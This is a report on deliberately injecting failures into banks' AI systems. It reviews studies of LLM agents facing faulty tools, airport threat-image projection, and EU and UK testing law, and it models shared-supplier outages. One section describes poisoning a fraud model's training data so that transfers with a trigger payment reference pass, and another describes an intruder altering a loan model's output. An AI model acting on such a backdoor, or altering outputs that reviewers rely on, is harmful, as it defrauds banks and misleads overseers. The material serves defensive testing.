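Researchers have recently begun to inject faults into systems built on language models. Most of the experiments break the tools that an AI agent uses, such as a program that looks up an account balance, and record how the agent responds. The agent has the role that staff would have in a test at a bank. The results are relevant to a bank that lets one AI system check or act on another's output.

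In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six language models 24 tasks, including trading and travel booking, in simulated environments. In most of the 1,920 trials, he planned for one tool call to fail partway through. The tool might time out, disappear or reject a renamed setting, and each time the agent received an error message. In other trials, the tool returned a believable wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

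The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the environments produce errors of their own. Some of the 58.8% may therefore be unrelated to the wrong value. Another AI model judged whether each agent had noticed, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the 92 trials that both classified.

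Telling the agents to check every result did not improve detection, so a bank should not assume that an AI monitor will catch wrong data just because its instructions tell it to be careful. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, although they changed their plans more often.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on problems that users and developers reported for 1,774 open-source tool projects. These included error messages, wrong or unusable answers, delays and requests that never received an answer. They tested two open-weight models, one six times the size of the other, in three software frameworks. Over 1,350 runs, the average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. The larger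 model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

Yet the agents finished 88% to 97% of their runs despite the faults, so a manager who tracked only finished tasks would have seen little wrong while the quality of the work collapsed. The size of the drop is a weaker guide to an ordinary day, because 91% of the injected faults were permanent, meaning they last until someone repairs them. Iannillo and colleagues point out that people are more likely to report permanent faults than brief ones, and they treat the mix as a stress test.

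*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar gap between obvious and hidden faults in five agent configurations. When a tool failed to run properly, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 trials, depending on the fault. When the tool returned bad data, they passed an average of 4.2 to 5.2.

Other researchers have injected faults closer to the AI model itself. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes injecting faults into model calls, tools, safety filters and messages between agents. A diagnostic program then had to find each fault from the system's records, with all signs of the injection removed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions AgentChaos, a tool that alters the responses a language model returns. Altering responses this way is the closest technical match to a bank replacing its own model's answers. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies Netflix's approach to AI agents,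 with faults that imitate those of live services.

| Experiment | What the researchers or engineers made fail | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Basiri and colleagues (2017) | Servers and calls between programs | Production |
| Basiri and colleagues (2019) | Calls between programs, for a sample of users | Production |
| Kraishan | Tools used by six models | Laboratory |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tools used by two models | Laboratory |
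| *AgentCheck* | Responses from tools | Laboratory |
| *When Agentic Executions Fail* | Model calls, tools, safety filters and messages | Laboratory |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Tools and program interfaces | Laboratory simulation of production faults |

The AI experiments put no customers at risk, but they also had no employees who might notice a wrong answer, become suspicious or take over by hand. Netflix's experiments involved real customers, and one of its fallbacks resembles the AI case, since customers see generally popular titles when personal recommendations are unavailable. But the 2019 platform could only make a service fail or slow down. It could not make one return a wrong answer, which is the failure a bank's staff are most likely to miss.

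### Fictional weapons in real baggage

Airports have injected wrong information into live work for years. Their security screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners might never see one, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag.

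The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the image again with the item removed; otherwise, security staff search the bag. When she misses a fictional gun, the system records the miss, but no gun gets onto the aircraft because none was in the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. Those who were better at finding the fictional items also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher raised a screener's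 odds of passing by almost half, which would move an average screener from 79% to about 85%.

The study shows that screeners' scores on fictional threats give some useful information about how well they find real ones, but not that the fictional threats make screeners better. The average score rose over the four years, but training, experience and familiarity with repeated images could all have contributed. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who worked without the fictional images.

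Poor realism is a further weakness, because a screener may learn to spot flaws in the injected image instead of the weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 injected images from another study period at a European airport. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images that showed the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

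A bank could adapt the method for loan officers who review an AI model's recommendations. The system would occasionally replace a correct refusal with a wrong approval. Once the officer responded, the system would reveal the change, restore the model's original answer and prompt the officer for a new decision. No applicant would receive the wrong answer, even if the officer missed it, and the only effect on the applicant would be a short delay.

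The officers would know that the bank inserts wrong answers, just as screeners know about the fictional weapons. Any extra care they took would last, as with a test announced without a date. The bank would need a long time to compare individual officers. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 insertions per screener to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability, and considerably more in later years, when most scores were high. At the airport's target rate of 2.9%, an officer would have to review nearly 3,500 applications to see 100 inserted wrong answers, which would take about 70 working days at 50 applications a day.

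The method would not show whether staff notice a gradual rise in approvals or can cope without the model. Airports supplement the method with covert tests, which resemble attack tests and cover manual searches as well as X-ray images.

### Poisoned models, faulty updates and control of the output

Some events seem to belong to both kinds of test. Suppose an attacker gains access to the data a bank uses to train its fraud model. He adds hundreds of fraudulent transfers with a particular payment reference and labels them as genuine. After the model is next trained, it releases any transfer with that reference and otherwise works normally.

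An attack test could show whether an intruder can reach the training data. Its flag might require testers to add one harmless, marked record. The test would not show whether anybody would notice the poisoned model. To test that, engineers could lower the scores of transfers with a chosen reference while a hidden check holds back the money. But the failure would need to look like an attacker's work, because an attacker would choose an error that does not show up in the daily totals, as a random error in 5% of scores might. The bank would therefore need threat intelligence to design this failure test, even though nobody breaks in. The source of the scenario is the least reliable of the five points for distinguishing the two tests.

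A supplier's update that makes a model less accurate is a simpler case. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "reconfiguration faults" for wrong settings that people introduce while changing a running system, for instance while installing a new software version. An attack test has little to offer here because there is no attacker to study or break-in to copy.

Suppose the model reads incomes from payslips and misreads 2% of them before the update and 4% afterwards. An officer who checks 200 payslips after the update would expect eight mistakes instead of four, which could be chance. Among 1,000 payslips, she would expect 40 instead of 20, which is hard to attribute to chance. An injected failure directly measures how many applications the bank processes before somebody raises the alarm. The bank could also try each new version on 1% of applications first, as some Netflix teams have begun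 to do with their experiment platform. That could stop a bad update early, but it would not show how staff respond to one that gets through. A test at one bank would also leave out the effect on other banks that receive the same update.

A simulated attack is most like an injected AI failure when its flag is control of the model's output. Suppose testers break into the server that passes a loan model's answers to the officers, and prove their control by changing the answer for an invented applicant. This is still an attack test, although it produces one wrong AI answer, because it shows that an intruder could alter the model's output, and the bank learns this even if no officer sees the answer. If the testers changed 20 answers to see whether the officers objected, they would be injecting a failure, and the test would be useful only if officers saw the answers and had a chance to respond.

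A bank could combine the two tests by having the testers stop at the flag and its own engineers inject the wrong answers at the same point in the system. The bank would then know that an attacker could cause the failure it was studying. The engineers would need their own plan, with a limit on harm and a way to withdraw each answer, because the testers wrote theirs assuming that nobody would act on the altered output. The engineers would also have to inject the failure before the control team tells the blue team about the attack, because defenders who knew of it would probably check every answer from that server.

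## Whether present rules allow an injected AI failure, and who wants such tests

Under EU rules, a bank can probably switch off an AI component on purpose while its fallback keeps the service running, but a threat-led test is not well suited to this. DORA's ordinary testing rules and the UK's operational resilience rules leave a bank more freedom. British MPs have called for AI stress tests, and regulators have promised several kinds. Their proposals mostly concern market shocks, attackers who use AI and trials of new products, rather than deliberate AI failures in live services.

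The legal analysis below is based on the wording of the delegated regulation, whose articles do not mention artificial intelligence. It is not an official interpretation, and a testing authority or a court could read the articles differently.

### The scenario that needs no known threat

Article 10(4) of the European Commission's delegated regulation allows at most one "non-threat-led" scenario per test, known in TIBER-EU as scenario-X. In a test with the minimum of three scenarios, the other two must be based on threat intelligence. A supplier's faulty update to an AI model would have to be the non-threat-led scenario, because studying criminals would not lead testers to it.

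Whether the update qualifies depends on the rest of the sentence, under which the scenario may be based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" with predictive value, given how threats to the bank are likely to develop. On a generous reading, "may" lets the bank choose between an imagined threat and no threat at all. On a stricter reading, the bank needs no present-day evidence of a threat but must still imagine one. It could then test an attack on an AI model that no criminal has tried yet, but not a supplier's mistake.

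DORA's definitions can be read either to allow or to exclude an injected AI failure. Its definition of a cyber threat, taken from the EU's Cybersecurity Act, covers any potential event that could disrupt systems or harm their users, which includes a faulty update. However, DORA defines a threat-led test as one that copies the methods of real-life threat actors, and the Commission requires the proposed scenarios to differ in their threat actors and techniques. The delegated regulation can fill in DORA's details but cannot change the kind of test DORA prescribes, so it is probably safer to assume that a test must imitate a real attacker.

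A bank could avoid this dispute by attributing the failure to an attacker. An intruder who controls a loan model's output could cause the same wrong answers as a bad update, and the loan officers would have the same chance to catch them. If threat intelligence supported the story, the scenario would count as threat-led and leave the free place for another scenario. But an attacker could not plausibly cause many failures. For example, a model may get worse over several months because borrowers' habits have changed.

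### Further scenarios in purple teaming

The joint exercise after the attack is another opportunity to inject an AI failure. Under Article 12(5), testers and defenders choose its topics together from the weaknesses they found and the issues they could not test during the attack. In Recital 24, the European Commission mentions exploring alternative scenarios on live systems.

If the testers reached the server that passes a fraud model's scores to the payment system and stopped there, the attack would leave open whether the bank could manage without the scores. Disconnecting the model for ten minutes would answer that question. Such a test fits the wording of Article 12(5) better than an unprompted AI failure fits Article 10(4).

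By this stage the blue team knows about the test, but the control team lead does not have to inform the rest of the bank. If the fraud analysts who work with the scores were not part of the blue team, they could still encounter the failure without warning. But if the testers never came close to reaching an AI system, it would be hard to present an AI failure as work left over from the test.

### Obstacles in the rest of the regulation

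The authority approves an attack plan only if it would lead to an effective threat-led test. Most of the plan's contents, such as flags and leg-ups, are meant for an intruder who has to work towards a target. An engineer who starts with full access to the model has no further access to gain, so a test manager could reasonably question whether such a scenario belongs in the plan.

A doubtful AI scenario could also put the attestation for the whole test at risk. The European Commission tells control teams to treat a refused attestation as one of the risks of a test. If the scenario led to a refusal, the bank could have no attestation after more than a year of work and have to repeat the test. It could learn the same thing under other rules without taking that risk. This may discourage banks more than any dispute over the meaning of "threat".

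The Commission also bans testers and threat intelligence providers from deliberately interrupting critical functions in any phase of the test. A bank probably could not avoid this ban by having its own engineers cause the failure as part of the test, because staff assigned as internal testers belong to the red team, and the outside testers may not take part in a forbidden act either. This particular ban does not apply to engineers who work outside the test.

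### Three acts and the ban on interruption

Switching off an AI component while its fallback works is the easiest case to defend, because the ban protects the continuity of a function, and card payments continue when simple rules replace the fraud model. The defence is weaker if the bank's scope document lists "fraud screening" separately from "card payments". The engineers then come closer to interrupting a function, although the rules still do some screening.

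The bank's position is weaker if the fallback fails and payments stop. The engineers did not want this outcome, but they ran the test to find out whether it would happen. If the bank had tried the fallback on a copy of the system the week before, it could show that it expected payments to continue. Otherwise, it would find it harder to deny that it had knowingly risked a critical function.

Lowering a model's accuracy is more debatable. Suppose the bank whose model misreads the income on 2% of payslips decided long ago that it could tolerate 5%. If engineers raise the error rate to 4% for one day, the service still runs all day at a quality the bank accepts, so it is hard to argue that they compromised its continuity.

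DORA's definition of a critical or important function supports this view. It mentions the "discontinued, defective or failed performance" of a function, which distinguishes a service that works badly from one that has stopped. The ban refers only to continuity. But the same argument would allow an error rate of 40%, and a lending service that misreads two payslips in five is not continuing in any useful sense, so the argument is convincing only for small errors. The regulation sets no tolerance for those either, so the bank's 5% figure is evidence that the test was modest but gives the bank no legal protection.

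The rules forbid stopping the function, even briefly and no matter who agrees to it. The text sets no minimum length for an interruption, and the Commission declined to adopt AFME's proposed exception for authorised interruptions, which makes it difficult to argue that consent was meant to be enough.

### DORA's ordinary tests

Most DORA testing does not involve hired attackers. Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to run a testing programme and to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Article 25 lists suitable methods, including scenario-based tests, performance tests and end-to-end tests. Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans yearly, including a switch from main to backup systems.

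A bank that turns off its fraud model to see whether simple rules can take over is making a very similar switch. Article 11 was probably written with a second data centre in mind, but a bank can still write the simple rules into its continuity plan and test them with the rest of the plan.

These articles do not require a threat, an attack plan or an authority's approval for each test. They also do not repeat the ban on deliberate interruption, and banks already take services offline for planned maintenance. Testers must be independent, though they can work for the bank. The engineers who built a lending model should not decide whether its fallback passed.

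The same freedom lets a bank meet the requirements with a much less demanding test, run on a copy of its systems and announced to the loan officers weeks in advance. No test manager will question the advance notice. Articles 24 and 25 permit live, secret tests but do not require them, which is a limitation for anyone who believes that only such tests show how people behave.

Wrong answers from a model also fit the rules less well than outages do. A continuity plan usually starts when somebody declares an incident, but a bank testing a faulty model mainly wants to know whether anybody would declare one. DORA describes an incident as harm to the security of systems that affects data or services. A model that has become less accurate because borrowers have changed may still have intact data and working software. A scenario-based test under Article 25 suits this case better than a continuity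 test under Article 11.

DORA's definition of an incident covers only events the firm did not plan, so an injected failure is not in itself an incident. But if the fallback then breaks down and customers cannot pay, that breakdown is unplanned, and the bank may have to report it.

### UK scenario tests and impact tolerances

In the UK, banks must set an impact tolerance for each important business service. This is the most disruption the service could suffer before it caused intolerable harm to customers or threatened the firm or the financial system. Firms measure it in time and can add other measures. They must be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and they must test whether they can.

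The FCA's guidance on these tests mentions paper exercises, simulations and the use of live systems. Its suggested scenarios include the loss of technology behind a service, the loss of an outside supplier, and the corruption or manipulation of important data. An unavailable AI model is clearly lost technology, and one that gives wrong answers resembles corrupted data. A UK bank could therefore include either failure in its testing plan without reading the rules much more broadly, and it could choose to test live.

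Suppose the bank has set a tolerance of 12 hours for disruption to card payments and switches off its fraud model for 30 minutes. Even if payments stopped for the whole test, the bank would use only one twenty-fourth of its tolerance. This suggests the risk is bearable, but a tolerance marks the point where harm becomes intolerable and does not entitle the bank to cause lesser harm.

Time is also a poor measure of the harm from wrong answers. A lending model that handles 200 applications a day and wrongly refuses 1% of them turns away 40 people in 20 working days without any disruption to the service. To test such a failure against a tolerance, the bank would need another measure, such as the number of wrong decisions it would accept before switching to manual review.

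The Consumer Duty, the FCA's standard for the treatment of retail customers, sets a firmer limit. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA's explanation of how its rules cover AI refers to this duty and to the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Under the duty, a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm to its customers, and an engineer who injects a wrong refusal can foresee the harm it will cause. The bank might argue that the test prevents greater harm later, but the customer it refuses today may not benefit.

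Banks could also run such tests as part of managing the risks of their models. The Bank of England issued principles for managing these risks in 2023 and intended them to cover AI among other techniques, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from its deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). The Bank's supervisors have discussed AI with the chief risk officers of large firms, and these discussions covered independent checks of models and continuous monitoring. An injected error would show whether that monitoring works, although the letter does not propose one.

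The table compares the three acts under these rules. It leaves aside the laws on decisions about individuals.

| Act | DORA threat-led test | DORA ordinary testing | UK scenario testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off an AI component while the fallback keeps the function running | Plausibly lawful, if the authority accepts the scenario | Plausibly lawful and close to a switch to backup systems | Plausibly lawful and close to a loss of technology |
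| Lowering its accuracy within a set tolerance | Arguable for small errors; the text sets no tolerance | Not expressly covered | Not expressly covered; the Consumer Duty limits harm |
| Stopping the function | Forbidden | No express ban, but the bank answers for the disruption | No express ban, but the bank must avoid foreseeable harm |

### Limits on decisions about individuals

A test that the testing rules permit would still have to comply with other laws. The ECB already wants a bank to obtain a thorough legal analysis for a TIBER-EU test, because testers may deceive employees and collect personal data. For an AI failure test, the lawyers would have to look mainly at the model's decisions about customers.

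The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a bank will have to follow the provider's instructions for using them. A deliberate error would be hard to reconcile with those instructions unless the provider had agreed to it. A bank that substantially modifies a supplier's system can also legally become its provider, which brings much heavier duties. Engineers can reduce this risk by leaving the model unchanged and replacing its output.

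The Act also has rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. They concern providers testing a system before it goes on the market, so they do not directly cover a fault in a system that a bank already uses. But they show what EU legislators expected of experiments on the public. With few exceptions, participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output. A bank that used volunteers and held back every wrong answer would come close to meeting both conditions.

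The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. A bank that deliberately records a false credit score for a real applicant has a weak legal position, and an applicant who suffers damage as a result can claim compensation. If a hidden check corrects the score within the hour and nobody outside the test acts on it, the legal risk looks much smaller, though the accuracy rule has no exception for tests. Using invented applicants avoids the problem because they have no data protection rights.

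The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This gives banks a reason not to inject failures. If a bank believed that its loan officers made the final decisions, but they accepted all 20 wrong scores it injected, it would learn that they had missed the errors. It would also have produced evidence that its lending decisions were automated.

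Errors in the customer's favour could also break the law. Under EU mortgage rules, a lender may grant a loan only if its assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. An injected approval could breach those rules, just as an injected refusal could breach the duty of fairness. For lending models, the mortgage rules and the duty of fairness probably restrict tests that inject wrong answers more than the ban on interruption does. Briefly switching off a fraud model raises fewer difficulties, provided that staff quickly correct any wrongly blocked payment.

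### What the Treasury Committee asked for

The best-known call for AI-specific stress tests is in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. It recommends that the Bank of England and the FCA conduct these tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks".

In a market stress test, an authority estimates what would happen to firms and prices if, for example, many trading programs sold the same bonds at once. It uses models and firms' own estimates because nobody would deliberately crash a real market. In a desk exercise, managers talk through an imagined incident. In live failure injection, testers make a real component fail while customers depend on it. Someone who supports market stress tests does not necessarily support the other two.

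The trade publication QA Financial interpreted the recommendation more broadly. It wrote that AI-specific stress testing would require firms to simulate failures, and linked this to how banks test their own software. The committee gave some support for that view when it complained that the authorities "do not conduct AI-specific cyber or market stress testing". But the recommendation's stated purpose concerns market shocks, and firms could simulate failures outside a live service.

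Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had come closer to the subject in his evidence to the MPs. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he suggested adversarial tests, which use AI techniques to find the conditions in which a model might not work. He also said that firms should examine their models for hidden flaws and have off switches. An off switch is only useful if the firm can manage without the model, which is what an AI failure test would check. Hall did not propose such a test, however. When an MP asked about planning for an AI-driven market crash, he said the Bank could use an AI scenario in a system-wide stress test like the one it had already carried out.

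### How the authorities replied

In her letter of 1 April 2026, Breeden rejected the MPs' charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She wrote that, besides simulating herding among AI traders, the Bank was studying a range of economic and market outcomes and would use the results to make sure its stress tests covered them.

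One sentence in the letter could cover more. Breeden wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in "various forms of cyber and operational testing of the financial sector". An operational test might well involve a bank whose lending model has failed. But she did not say whether the AI in these scenarios would be a firm's own or an attacker's, or whether any test would be live. The examples she gave elsewhere concern attackers. A taskforce that the Bank supports had published two severe but plausible scenarios, both about criminals using new AI technologies.

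Breeden's account of the risks supports failure tests better than her plans do. The Financial Policy Committee is monitoring the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions and the operational risks of relying on AI suppliers. It has also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. In April it saw no sign that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though it thought the risks could grow rapidly. An opponent of live tests could take this as a reason to wait, but a supporter could reply that a bank can practise more safely while it still has staff who remember how to do the work without the model.

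Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that the FCA replied by pointing to its work with firms through supervision, sandboxes and "live testing". In live testing, firms try out AI in real markets with the FCA's support to find out whether it works, and they do their best to make it work. This is some evidence that the FCA will accept carefully supervised experiments with real customers, but not that it would accept deliberate errors. Its existing expectation that firms maintain fallbacks supports failure tests more directly.

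The Treasury relied mainly on existing rules, which already require firms to manage the risks of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. It disputed that the framework was ineffective and said it was gathering evidence on which technology suppliers to bring under direct oversight. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, was more satisfied with the Bank than with the Treasury. CNA quotes her as "pleased to see the Bank of England is grasping the nettle to some extent". She was satisfied with a letter about scenarios and simulations, which suggests that she was not insisting on injecting failures into live systems.

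### Plans in the second half of 2026

The ECB's strongest AI-related demand on euro-area banks has concerned attacks. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* describes a letter of 7 July 2026 from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, to the chief executives of the largest banks. She gave them until 31 October to submit action plans against attackers who use advanced AI to find and exploit software flaws. The ECB considers that advanced AI makes existing risks faster and larger without creating entirely new kinds of risk. A bank could carry out its plan in full without learning what would happen if its own AI gave wrong answers.

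In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's wider effects. The article mentions the idea alongside the Bank's current stress test of private markets, which suggests that the AI test would focus on markets and losses.

The Bank's firmest plan is the 2027 operational resilience stress test, which it confirmed in November and which will include threats from advanced AI. It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter. Earlier stress tests in the series had firms work through a hypothetical incident, which in 2022 involved corrupted payment data. The Bank could adapt that format to a faulty AI model fairly easily. Managers would have to explain how they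 would discover the fault and what they would do next, but the people who review the model's answers would not be given a wrong answer to catch.

Banks can already plan to switch off an AI component briefly under their ordinary testing programmes, without waiting for the authorities to propose a live test. They can also use the European supervisory authorities' public question-and-answer process to ask how to interpret DORA. A useful first question would be whether testers may switch off an AI component when its fallback keeps the critical function running.

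## Testing an AI provider that many firms share

When an AI supplier that many banks share stops working, all of them need their fallbacks at once. A test at one bank cannot show what would happen then, because the other banks are operating normally during the test. EU law allows several firms to test a shared supplier together, but only through a simulated attack in which the testers may not deliberately stop a critical function.

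Suppliers already cause many of the sector's failures. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025. About 29% of these (roughly 980) originated with outside suppliers, while only about 10% of all incidents concerned cybersecurity. There were probably far fewer than 980 separate supplier failures, because many firms can report the same outage.

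A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 disrupted several firms in Europe for hours, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours.

### Ten banks with the same backup

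Suppose ten banks use an AI model from supplier A to screen outgoing transfers for fraud. Each plans to switch to supplier B if A fails. Each bank sends 1,000 requests a minute, and B has spare capacity for 3,000 a minute.

The ten banks test their plans in different months. Each bank blocks its connection to A for half an hour, B screens the transfers instead, and the bank records a success. All ten results are correct. Then A fails for a day, and B receives 10,000 requests a minute from all ten banks. If B accepts the first three banks to connect, the other seven have no AI model.

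B might instead share its spare capacity equally. Each bank would then get answers to 300 of its 1,000 requests a minute, and all ten would have a growing queue of unscreened transfers. B's existing customers could suffer too, unless B gave their requests priority.

A test with two or three banks would not have exposed the problem, because at least four would have to switch to B at once. B could then answer only 75% of their requests. The banks don't know which competitors have also chosen B, so none of them could work out how many others to invite.

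An authority could find the problem without a live test by asking each bank which backup it would use and how many requests it would send, then asking B how much spare capacity it has. EU authorities already collect some of this information. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities use to identify important suppliers. However, a bank that plans to sign with B only in an emergency would have no contract with B to enter in its register.

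The banks could also pay B to reserve capacity for them. B would then have to add room for 7,000 more requests a minute or turn seven banks away. Those seven would learn about the shortage when they tried to sign the contract rather than during an outage. But reserved capacity costs money every month, and a bank that has just passed its own test may see little reason to pay.

Ten banks can also share a weakness that is harder to find. A and B may both run on the same cloud, so one outage would disable both. A bank that tests its fallback by blocking A will not discover this, because the cloud still works and B responds normally.

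Wrong answers do more harm when many banks share a model. A self-employed applicant whom one bank's lending model wrongly refuses can try another bank, but if ten banks use the same faulty model, she may get the same refusal from all of them. A test at one bank would therefore underestimate the harm to her, even if it measured that bank's error rate exactly.

### What DORA offers

When a threat-led test covers a supplier's systems, Article 26(3) of DORA requires the bank to take the steps needed for the supplier to participate. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with the law and has to secure the supplier's cooperation by contract. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists participation in these tests among the obligations that firms must impose on suppliers that support critical or important functions.

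This arrangement still tests only one bank. If all ten banks included A in their own tests, A would face ten separate attacks, and none of them would show how the banks would cope together.

Article 26(4) of DORA allows a pooled test, in which several firms test a supplier they share. This option applies when the supplier's participation could reasonably be expected to harm the quality or security of its services to customers that DORA does not cover, or the confidentiality of their data (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A hospital that uses the same AI model would be one such customer. The bank and the supplier can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire the external testers, while one designated financial firm directs the test.

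Pooling therefore depends on possible harm to the supplier's other customers, not on the risk that many banks will fail together. Recital 60, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, limits pooled tests to cases where such harm is in question. A large AI company that serves many industries would probably meet the condition, but a specialist supplier that works only for EU banks might not, even if the ten banks depended on it just as heavily.

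If the supplier hires the testers, they owe their contractual duties to the supplier, which helps it protect other customers' data. But the supplier is then paying the people looking for its weaknesses, so the designated firm has to make sure they test the right things.

### Running a pooled test

When a bank wants a pooled test, its authority contacts the authorities of the other firms, and together they assess whether the test is feasible. The European Commission requires these authorities to choose the designated firm based on the services the supplier provides and the efficiency of the test. That firm's authority leads the test unless the authorities agree otherwise, and the other authorities can take part as they would in a cross-border test.

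The designated firm supplies the documents to the lead authority and monitors the test. Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, every participating firm must still complete all the usual steps, from the scope document to the remediation plan. Pooling may therefore spare the supplier repeated tests without saving the firms much paperwork.

Each bank's control team also does its own risk assessment and sets its own precautions. The designated firm's control team, with help from the others, assesses the extra risks of testing several firms together. This division makes sense for supplier A. If testers crashed the server its customers log in to, each bank might expect to cope for an hour by holding its transfers, but ten banks doing this at once could leave other banks short of money they expected that day.

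The Commission does not specify what happens if only one bank wants to halt a pooled test. A pool of ten banks may have ten control team leads, each with the power to suspend a test. The banks should agree in advance that any of them can stop the testers' work on the supplier's systems, because a problem there could spread to all of them.

At least one scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's systems that support the banks' critical functions. For example, testers might break into the program that A uses to manage customer accounts and prove that they could close the accounts of all ten banks. They would then stop, because the rules ban deliberate interruption. The banks would learn that a single intruder could cut them all off, but not that B has room for only three of them.

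A joint test, by contrast, covers companies that belong to one group and share systems, or that use the same technology provider within a group.

| | Pooled test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Several financial firms that use the same outside supplier | Several financial firms that share systems within a group or use the same intra-group provider |
| Reason for the arrangement | An ordinary test could harm the supplier's customers outside DORA | A single test may save money and staff time without weakening the results |
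| Required scenario | Includes the outside supplier's systems | Includes the group provider's systems, if one is involved |
| Risk assessment | One by each firm, plus one of the shared risks | One by each firm, plus one of the shared risks |

The ten-bank problem is easier to solve when the banks are subsidiaries of one group. If all ten relied on the same internal backup model, the parent company could add up how much capacity they need and order more. It could also make them all switch to the backup on the same afternoon, under the ordinary testing rules, without asking a competitor for help.

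### How many parties to include

Outsiders cannot easily count pooled tests. The attestation names the other firms and any suppliers that took part, but the lead authority gives it to the tested firms, and the Commission does not require anyone to publish it. Any completed tests are probably few and recent, because the detailed rules took effect only in July 2025 and a test can take more than a year.

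The ECB recommends limiting the number of parties in a TIBER-EU test because each additional one makes the test harder to organise. The participants have to work out who runs which system, how many scenarios each firm needs, and whether to write separate reports or a combined one. The ECB wants one control team to lead, and suggests that the teams settle their differences before they meet the authorities. It also considers a test with several firms useful only if they depend on the same systems, especially for critical functions.

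The test is also harder to keep secret. If each of the ten banks has a control team of five, 50 people know about the test before anyone at the supplier does. One careless remark could warn the defenders at all ten banks.

This advice makes sense for an attack test, because one intruder in A's systems can reveal the same weakness whether two banks take part or ten. But a test of shared backups may find nothing unless enough banks take part, which in the example means at least four. An authority that wanted to keep the test small could first work out B's limit on paper and then invite just enough banks to check it.

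### Obstacles on the supplier's side

An AI supplier's standard contract may forbid customers from overloading its service or testing its defences without permission. Under DORA, the contract for a critical function must provide for threat-led tests, but a supplier could reasonably argue that this does not oblige it to give wrong answers on purpose. UK banks seem to have limited influence over suppliers, since most respondents in the Bank of England's survey relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for their most important external AI systems.

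The European supervisory authorities' statement on advanced AI, issued on 31 July 2026, set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks but, as Mondaq notes, placed no new legal obligations on AI suppliers. A bank that wants its supplier's help with a failure test therefore has to negotiate for it. The contract would need to specify the fault, its maximum duration, which staff may know about it, and who pays if something goes wrong. Banks would be more likely to get such a clause if several of them asked for the same one.

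Testing could also disrupt the supplier's other customers. If A switched off its model to test the ten banks, the hospital would lose the model too. A could instead reject only requests from the banks' accounts. The banks would see the same error messages as in a real outage, and the hospital would be unaffected. To test wrong answers, A could send the banks' requests to an altered copy of the model. Neither method would show how quickly A's engineers could repair a real fault.

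The supplier may also be outside the authority's territory. A test manager in Frankfurt can approve a bank's plan but cannot order engineers in California to carry out their part of it. Dealing with a local subsidiary only partly solves this. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5* (informationmatters) notes that the first four suppliers the UK placed under direct oversight are American-owned, but the designated companies are incorporated in Luxembourg, Ireland and the UK. The people who could change the model, or withdraw it from a continent, may work for the parent company.

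### Simulating the failure at the bank's connection

A bank can avoid most of these obstacles by making the supplier appear to fail. Requests to an outside AI model usually leave the bank through a gateway, a program that forwards them and returns the answers. Engineers can set the gateway to do any of the following:

- block every request, as if the supplier were down
- hold each answer for ten seconds, as if the supplier were slow
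- return an error for 70% of requests, as if the supplier were overloaded
- replace some correct answers with wrong ones

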